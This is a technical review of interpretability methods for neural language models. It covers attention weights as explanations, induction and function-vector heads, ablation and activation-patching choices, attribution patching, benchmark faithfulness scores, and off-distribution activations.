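In the late 2010s, text classification models typically used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passed the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ to a classifier. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the decision.

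Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. The average rank correlation between attention and gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. A correlation of 0.4 means that the two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order.

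Jain and Wallace then intervened on the attention weights while keeping every hidden state $h_t$ fixed. When they shuffled the weights among the words, many predictions barely changed, even where the original weights had concentrated on a few words. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling did change the prediction for patients the model had classed as diabetic, probably because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

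Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their main model attended to whole sentences. On four datasets of reviews and questions, the decision stayed the same in 84% to 90% of documents both when they zeroed the highest weight and when they zeroed a random one. The sentence with the highest weight was therefore necessary for the decision in at most 16% of documents. That rate is low, but a review may well repeat its verdict in several sentences, in which case no single sentence is necessary.

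To allow for this, they removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In ten of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

The recurrent network explains much of this. By the time the attention layer acts, each $h_t$ may contain information from the whole text. Suppose the vectors at three words each support a positive verdict, with scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Because the weights add up to 1, the total is always between 1.9 and 2.1, so shuffling the weights barely changes it. When Serrano and Smith trained models without a recurrent network, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did. Jain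 and Wallace likewise found much higher correlations, of 0.48 to 0.84, in models that processed each word separately. An attention weight measures how much the classifier takes from a position, so it reliably indicates how much the classifier uses the word there only if the position still mostly represents that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the search for alternative weights. Film reviews in the data average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. A real attention layer also has to compute its weights from the text, while Jain and Wallace could choose new ones freely for every review. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to match the original predictions while attending to different words.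 They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, although the attention differed less than in the free search.

They also gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to attend differently. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. This is closer to a probing result than a causal one, because it shows what another model can do with the weights.

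They also retrained the classifier with all attention weights fixed to be equal. Its F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. Changing the attention should hardly matter on a task that hardly needs it, so the failures on such tasks are weak evidence about attention in general.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. But the second models are separate networks, so they can't show whether the original network depends on its own weights. Shuffling those weights in the original network tests this directly. Attention failed this test on many texts but passed it on the diabetic patients. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes these results as one reason researchers turned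 from displaying attention to ablating heads.

### Induction heads

Attention patterns in transformers have sometimes predicted the effect of an intervention very well. In Sharma's bracket networks, for example, blocking a single attention link removed nearly all long-distance accuracy. The best-known pattern belongs to the *induction head*. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict "Curie" next.

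Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure this with a sequence of 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ followed by a copy $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$. For a head $a$, the induction score is

$$\text{induction}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_a(r'_i,\, r_{i+1})$$

where $A_a(x, y)$ is the attention that the head pays to token $y$ when it processes token $x$. Each term therefore measures attention from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. They divide by the head's total attention, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences. The score depends only on where the head looks.

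*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented early evidence for the proposal that induction heads drive *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt to do better on later ones. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads appeared during training at the same time as in-context learning improved, and ablating the heads made in-context learning worse. The paper measured in-context learning as the loss (prediction error) on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, since a model that learns from context should have a lower loss later in the text.

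Ablating most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. This can happen even when an ablation makes the model worse, because the measure is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose these losses are 4.0 and 3.5, a difference of 0.5. If an ablation damages ordinary prediction and they rise to 4.4 and 3.6, the difference grows to 0.8 because the extra context at the 500th token makes up for some of what the model has lost.

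### Comparison with function vector heads

In-context learning more often means something else, namely doing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads matter for this, and compared them with *function vector heads*, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these, they took a prompt with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output $\bar{a}$ on intact prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

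$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ gives the model's probabilities.

One study used mean ablation on between 1% and 20% of the attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads passed the usual control, since ablating them lowered accuracy on the tasks more than ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads did.

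That result was confounded because heads that ranked high on one score tended to rank high on the other, even though the top 2% of heads by each score overlapped little, and not at all in seven of the models. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads also removes some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

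The comparison slightly favours function vector heads because their score measures a causal effect on tasks of this kind, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt limited this advantage by finding the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. The result for induction heads doesn't depend on this comparison, because the relevant control is random heads.

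It also doesn't refute the original claim. In models with over 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for the few-example tasks. So whether the induction finding survives depends on how "in-context learning" is defined, the size of the model and whether the control accounts for a correlated kind of head.

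The timing of the heads' appearance during training could not have distinguished the two explanations. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, but many had started as induction heads and later lost that pattern. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex mechanism that replaces it.

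### Stronger patterns and greater reliance

If a higher induction score meant that a model relied more on induction, models trained to have stronger induction heads should lose more accuracy when those heads are ablated. Sabry and Belz (2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*) trained models of three sizes on ordinary text, and others on text mixed with short random sequences that repeated forwards, backwards or in either direction. They ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and tested the models on tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy after ablating induction heads, then after ablating random heads.

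| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copying | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward copying | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 12 cases. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment. Sabry and Belz did not repeat the second experiment, which left function vector heads intact. The control is noisy, since removing random heads raised accuracy by 17% in one model. The selection of induction heads is also broad, with at least one taken from every layer. In the smallest model trained on ordinary text, only three of the selected heads had a positive induction score.

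At every size, the model trained on ordinary text lost the most when its induction heads were ablated. At the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises had produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but the models relied on them less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra heads act as backups for one another. At a billion parameters, however, the model trained on ordinary text had both the more widespread induction pattern and the largest loss, so the score and the ablation agree at that size.

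Ablating a head can have the opposite of the effect its attention pattern suggests. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 180 small transformers that could handle unfamiliar inputs either by their nested structure or by a simpler linear rule. Some had heads whose attention followed the nesting. Ablating one type, which detects violations of the structure, made the models rely less on nesting, as one would expect, but ablating another type, which matches signs, made them rely on it more.

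### Ablating the intended head

These comparisons assume that the ablation removes the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that failed to do this. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads into one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them before the result is added to the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing instead of before it, when the slice already contained output from every head.

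Suppose two heads output 2 and 3, and a matrix returns their sum and difference, so the layer writes (5, −1). Removing the first head correctly means setting its output to zero before the matrix is applied, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first entry to zero after the matrix is applied gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two sets of top five heads had none in common. A single misplaced line of code could therefore make a published ranking of heads almost unrelated to the correct one.

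With the correct method, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts a typical probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen five. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the intact model was right 99.5% of the time, and the right word's probability could fall a good deal without causing a mistake.

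But most of these five heads are not ones that would be selected by an induction score. Three are in the first layer, which can't contain induction heads because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. The ablations also hurt the model on arithmetic. The extra damage on the copying task was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and even less so in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). In GPT-2, the ablations clearly support the claim that the five heads affect copying, but not that they specialise in it. The selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, did pass the test for specialisation.

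### Layers ranked by similarity

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before a user's message to set a chatbot's role, tone or limits. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated which layers these prompts affect. Probes couldn't narrow this down because, in 14 models, they classified system prompts into five categories with at least 85% accuracy at every layer.

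They turned to a similarity measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ contain a layer's activations on the same question with and without the system prompt, after subtracting the averages. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens' activations keep the same arrangement, even if it has rotated or changed scale. Across 20 system prompts and 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the share of layers with an average CKA below 0.95 ranged from 3.6% to 68.8%.

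The causal test took the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest. For each set, Usama and Chang ran the model with the system prompt but patched in activations from a run without it, and measured the change $\delta$ in the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if

$$|\delta_{\text{affected}}| > |\delta_{\text{unaffected}}| + 0.01$$

Sixteen of the 17 models passed, a survival rate of 94%. In the three largest, patching the low-CKA layers changed the measure by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03. If the ranking contained no information, each model would pass at most half the time. The probability of 16 or more passes among 17 independent models would then be at most about 1 in 7,000. Several of the models belong to the same family, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

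However, each model's result is based on only ten queries, all requests for Python code. If the answers to one query change from code to prose, the average can move by as much as 0.1, ten times the margin for passing. A change that size could overturn a narrow pass, but not the large gaps in the biggest models.

A more serious problem is that the two sets of patches differ in size. Usama and Chang chose the low-CKA layers because the system prompt changes them most, so patching replaces their activations with very different ones. In the high-CKA layers, patching mostly replaces activations with similar ones, so one would expect little effect even if those layers were essential. A fairer control would disturb both sets of layers equally. The experiment shows that undoing a large change has more effect than undoing a small one, but it doesn't show that the model acts on the prompt in the low-CKA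 layers.

Only SmolLM2-1.7B failed. Usama and Chang attribute this to how few of its layers the prompts affect, and only one of its 24 layers has a CKA below 0.95. But Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed, even though it also has only one such layer, out of 28.

Usama and Chang claim that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. Their evidence is that safety prompts lowered CKA below 0.95 in only 7.3% of layers, compared with 50.3% for persona prompts. The patching experiment doesn't test this claim, because it counts code-like lines rather than refusals. CKA is also insensitive to small changes in activations. Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, so a change a tenth as large lowers CKA by roughly a hundredth as much. They also cite evidence that refusal depends on a single direction, so a safety prompt could alter the model's behaviour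 by shifting activations slightly along that direction while leaving CKA near 1.

### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* uses gradient attribution to estimate the effect of patching each component, without a separate run for each. For an activation $a$ and an output measure $m$, such as a logit difference, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{original}}}$$

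This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it is exact when $m$ changes linearly between the two activations. It overestimates an effect when a later layer stops responding soon after the patch begins, and it can miss a large effect when the layer has stopped responding before then.

For example, let $m = 10 / (1 + e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 10. The original activation $a$ is 6 and the patched one is 0.

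- The true effect is a fall from 9.98 to 5.00, or −4.98.
- The gradient at 6 is only about 0.025, so attribution patching estimates −6 × 0.025 = −0.15.

The estimate captures 3% of the effect, so a researcher who kept only components with an estimated effect of at least 1 would discard this one. The estimate can also be too low for an attention head that gives almost all its weight to one token, because small changes to the head's scores barely alter the weights.

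*Integrated gradients* fix this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. The gradients at 0.6, 1.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.4 average 0.83, which gives an estimate of −4.98. This requires several gradient calculations instead of one.

Even accurate estimates of each component's effect may not sum to the components' combined effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each head by how far its output points towards one answer and away from another. It uses the scores only to rank heads and doesn't treat their sum as the effect of intervening on all the heads together, because later components and the final rescaling step can respond nonlinearly.

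### Attribution and exact patching in a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits built from estimated effects with circuits built from exact ones. Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The researchers keep the top-ranked connections, patch all the others with activations from a different prompt, and calculate

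$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the output measure with only the circuit intact, $m(N)$ is its value for the full network, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with everything patched. A circuit that behaves like the full network on this measure has $f = 1$. They repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and the final score is the area between $f$ and 1, so lower is better.

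The table gives scores for working out who received a gift and for answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

| Ranking method | GPT-2 small, gift | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, gift | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
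| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Vector similarity | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Attribution patching beat random circuits on all 11 model-task combinations in the benchmark. It nearly matched exact patching on GPT-2 small and did much better than exact patching on Qwen.

The approximation may have beaten exact patching partly because exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Mueller and colleagues also point out that exact patching measures each connection separately, while the test removes many at once. Even the exact effect of one connection is therefore only an estimate of how much it matters to a circuit. The scores also don't show how closely the estimated effects match the exact ones for individual connections, and the benchmark paper cites earlier work that found the match to be poor. A ranking of connections can still produce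 a good circuit even if many of the estimated effects are wrong.

The vector similarity method keeps a connection if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads, without intervening or calculating gradients. It beat random circuits on nine of the 11 combinations, but in three of those by no more than 0.03. Attribution patching scored higher than vector similarity on all 11. Part of attribution patching's advantage may come from using the same pairs of prompts as the test, since circuits chosen with another kind of ablation generally did worse.

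A second part of the benchmark tests variables inside an activation. Researchers propose features that represent, say, the letter of the correct answer, swap in their values from another question, and count how often the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For the answer letter in Gemma-2 2B on the multiple-choice task, SAE features achieved 76%, averaged across layers, and the activation's own dimensions achieved 89%. Training on interventions had selected the best subset in both cases, so the SAE's features were less useful candidates. Directions trained from scratch on interventions reached 95%.

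No method reliably found the carried digit in two-digit addition. The best result in any layer of Llama-3.1 8B was 66%, and all the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Either these models add without a separate variable for the carry, or that variable lies outside the two token positions the researchers searched.

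## Activations the network never produces

The causal tests in the earlier sections all changed an activation, sometimes to a value the network could not have produced by itself. An *off-distribution activation* is an internal state that an intervention creates but ordinary inputs don't. The later layers never received such states during training, so training didn't shape how they respond to them. If behaviour changes after the intervention, the network may have needed the missing information, or the later layers may only have reacted to an unfamiliar activation. In the second case, we learn little about how the network normally works.

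### One neuron, three replacements

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text. Zero ablation sets it to 0, ten standard deviations below its mean. Mean ablation sets it to 10, near the centre of its usual range. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input, a value it ordinarily takes.

A normal value can still be part of an abnormal combination. Let $a$ be this neuron's activation, and suppose that a second neuron's activation $b$ always equals $a$. A later unit computes $\max(0,\, b - a - 1)$, so it is off for every ordinary input. If a researcher ablates only the first neuron, the result depends on the replacement:

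- With zero, the later unit switches on for practically every input, with a typical value of 9.
- With the mean, it switches on whenever $b$ is above 11, which is about 16% of inputs if the activations follow a bell curve.
- With a resampled value, $a$ and $b$ are unrelated, and it switches on for about 24% of inputs.

Resampling therefore breaks the fit between these neurons more often than mean ablation does, even though it uses only real values.

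In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching individual neurons almost always leads eventually to activations the network would not produce on its own. Suppose the network's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The only shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

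Without a control, this extra damage makes the survival rate too high, because even useless components seem to matter. But a control can also make the rate too low. If removing random components already ruins the network, removing one that matters can't do noticeably more damage, so a true finding fails the test. This nearly happened with BERT's dependency labels.

### Noise or a similar token

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically discuss this problem for activation patching, in 2023, although researchers studying input attributions had raised similar concerns a few years earlier. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. *Gaussian noise* adds large random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens. *Symmetric token replacement* swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another, so the model still receives an ordinary sentence.

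In 2022, Meng and co-workers used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped tokens. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since swapping tokens gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

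In GPT-2 small's circuit for working out who received a gift, the two methods detected different heads, and patching with noise wrongly suggested that one first-layer head made the model worse. This head normally helps by attending from the second mention of a name to the first, but noise largely removed that attention pattern.

Zhang and Nanda looked for further signs of off-distribution behaviour in the heads that copy the name into the answer. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, their attention was 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. This is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because the noise hides which name the sentence repeats, and a working head might well divide its attention without that information.

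A second experiment is more convincing. The copying heads depend on another group, the S-Inhibition heads, which direct them away from the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, recovery was 1.04 with the swap but 0.49 with noise, and in the noisy run the copying heads' attention did not return to normal. They still call the evidence tentative. If they are right, noise can raise or lower a survival rate. It can raise the rate by producing a taller peak, which helps a finding reach a fixed threshold. It can lower the rate by leaving the circuit partly broken, which makes restoring a useful component look ineffective.

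The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of each name instead of the second mention of the repeated name, they found all three copying heads with almost every combination of corruption method and measure.

### Probability or logit difference

Two heads in the same circuit lower the score of the correct name. After a swap, the model gave that name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the probability by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. Both heads were detected when the effect was measured by the logit difference, which has no such floor.

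When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could not use probability to detect either of the heads that suppress that name. A survival rate based on probability will therefore be too low for components that suppress an answer.

The choice of metric also changed where facts seemed to be stored. With swapped tokens, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token therefore looks much better supported when the effect is measured by probability.

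### Choosing the least harmful value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablating a component degrades a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. *Spoofing* supplies false information, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or may conflict with what they receive from other components.

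To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. The average runs over the task's inputs $D$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

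The table is based on the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the gift task. The first column of figures gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching in activations from the same sentence with different names.

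| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with patching from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

Zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, mean ablation three times as much, and resampling between five and six times as much. None of these replacements contains information about the current input, so they all remove the same amount of it, and Li and Janson attribute the differences in damage to spoofing. Patching from a matched prompt did only slightly more damage than the optimal constant, which supports Zhang and Nanda's preference for swapping tokens.

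Li and Janson define optimal ablation as the method that does the least damage of any that ignore the input, so its low figures don't show that the constant is a natural activation. Gradient descent could find a value that the network never produces but that pushes the output towards common answers. With a fixed threshold for damage, fewer findings survive optimal ablation, and some of those that fail had passed under other methods only because of spoofing.

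Li and Janson also used an optimal constant instead of noise to hide the subject in Meng's factual-recall test. For windows of five attention layers at the prompt's last token, the largest recovery rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while average recovery for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Less disruptive corruption therefore concentrated the result here, whereas it had nearly removed the peak in Zhang and Nanda's MLP experiment.

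### When zero and the mean agree

The choice of replacement value matters more when a component's usual activation is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on units selected for their response to grammar. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the units' mean activations were very close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the units' means are often far from zero. Much of the early evidence on patching comes from GPT-2, so it may overstate how much this choice matters in other models.

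*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds similar results with zero and mean ablation, and its finding survives both. Removing five Llama-3.1-8B heads that matter for school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%.

Zero ablation can also be the right test for some claims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that mean ablation keeps a head's average output. So if a head adds the same useful vector for every input, only zero ablation will reveal that the model needs it.

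*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely separated the groups of heads. *Thinking Sparks!* interprets a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output. That claim is suitably narrow, but choosing a replacement value because it separates the groups makes a positive result more likely.

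### Scores for whole circuits

These choices matter more when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit at once, as in the MIB benchmark. They do this to measure the circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in measuring faithfulness, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviewed had made the same six choices.

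The researchers who found the gift circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had replaced components outside the circuit with their means, at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues varied the method:

- Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. With specified token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using resampled values instead of means lowered it.
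- Ablating at every token position lowered it as well.
- Computing the means from more prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The same circuit could therefore pass or fail a threshold of 80% depending on the method.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 3.3 / 4.1 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

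Miller and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement is about what the circuit should do. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and has no effect, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection is part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but they made none once the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation.

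Some of the instability has other causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that components' importance varies from input to input in GPT-2 small even with exact patching. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a newer way of scoring connections usually selected more consistent circuits than an established one, but not reliably more faithful ones. The researchers suggest that patching every excluded connection creates activations away from the path along which they calculated the scores.

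### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call activations that differ from natural ones *divergent*. They measured divergence with the *Earth Mover's Distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. They tested three interventions: patching with the difference between two averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains directions so that swapping values along them gives the predicted answers. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

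Some activations the network never produces are harmless. If the next layer uses only the first of two numbers, changing the second doesn't affect that layer's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 1 to 50 doesn't affect their output.

Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. Three units contribute to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural A inputs switch on the first or second unit, and no natural input switches on the third. To turn a B into an A, they add the difference between the classes' average activations, much as in mass-mean steering. One of the two B inputs then gets a positive score through the first unit, as a real A might, and the other gets one entirely through the third. Both interventions produce the predicted answer, but the second is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

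A mean can be unlike every activation that went into it. In this network, for example, the average of the two natural A activations scores 0, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

The third unit undermines the claim that the network normally uses this direction, but not the claim that adding this vector can control the answer. Counting successful control of this kind as evidence for natural mechanisms makes the survival rate too high.

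To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On simulated data, training on a version of the term alone gave a distance of 0.007, while training on the answers gave 0.032, both with accuracy above 99%. Directions with less divergence also worked better on new classes. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids units like the third one.

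### Distance from natural activations

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance can identify such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off again to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

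Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor way to identify successful interventions that used a hidden pathway. When the models had to choose "he" or "she", its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The successes that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway. On a second task, verb agreement, the best AUROC was 0.62.

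A test on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each of these neurons to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but on the three larger models it fell to 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

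When they applied the same test to the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions, including whole-activation patching and ordinary DAS, depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that errors from out-of-range neurons are rare. Errors from unusual combinations could still be common, because with the planted pathways the test had caught no more than 2.6% of those cases, compared with 80–94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons.

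Software that checks distance can also reject good findings. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much the activation normally varies in each direction, and it grows with the number of dimensions. In a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a typical point is about 8 from the centre, so without a correction for dimension, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. The library then labels a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. Components that matter also have large effects, so discarding these patches would understate the survival rate.

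### Other checks on a causal test

It also helps if a study reports results with more than one replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean values for this reason. Repeating the same ablation on new data does not provide the same check. Huang's zero-ablation rankings of GPT-2's heads on two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974, but any error caused by using zero would appear in both.

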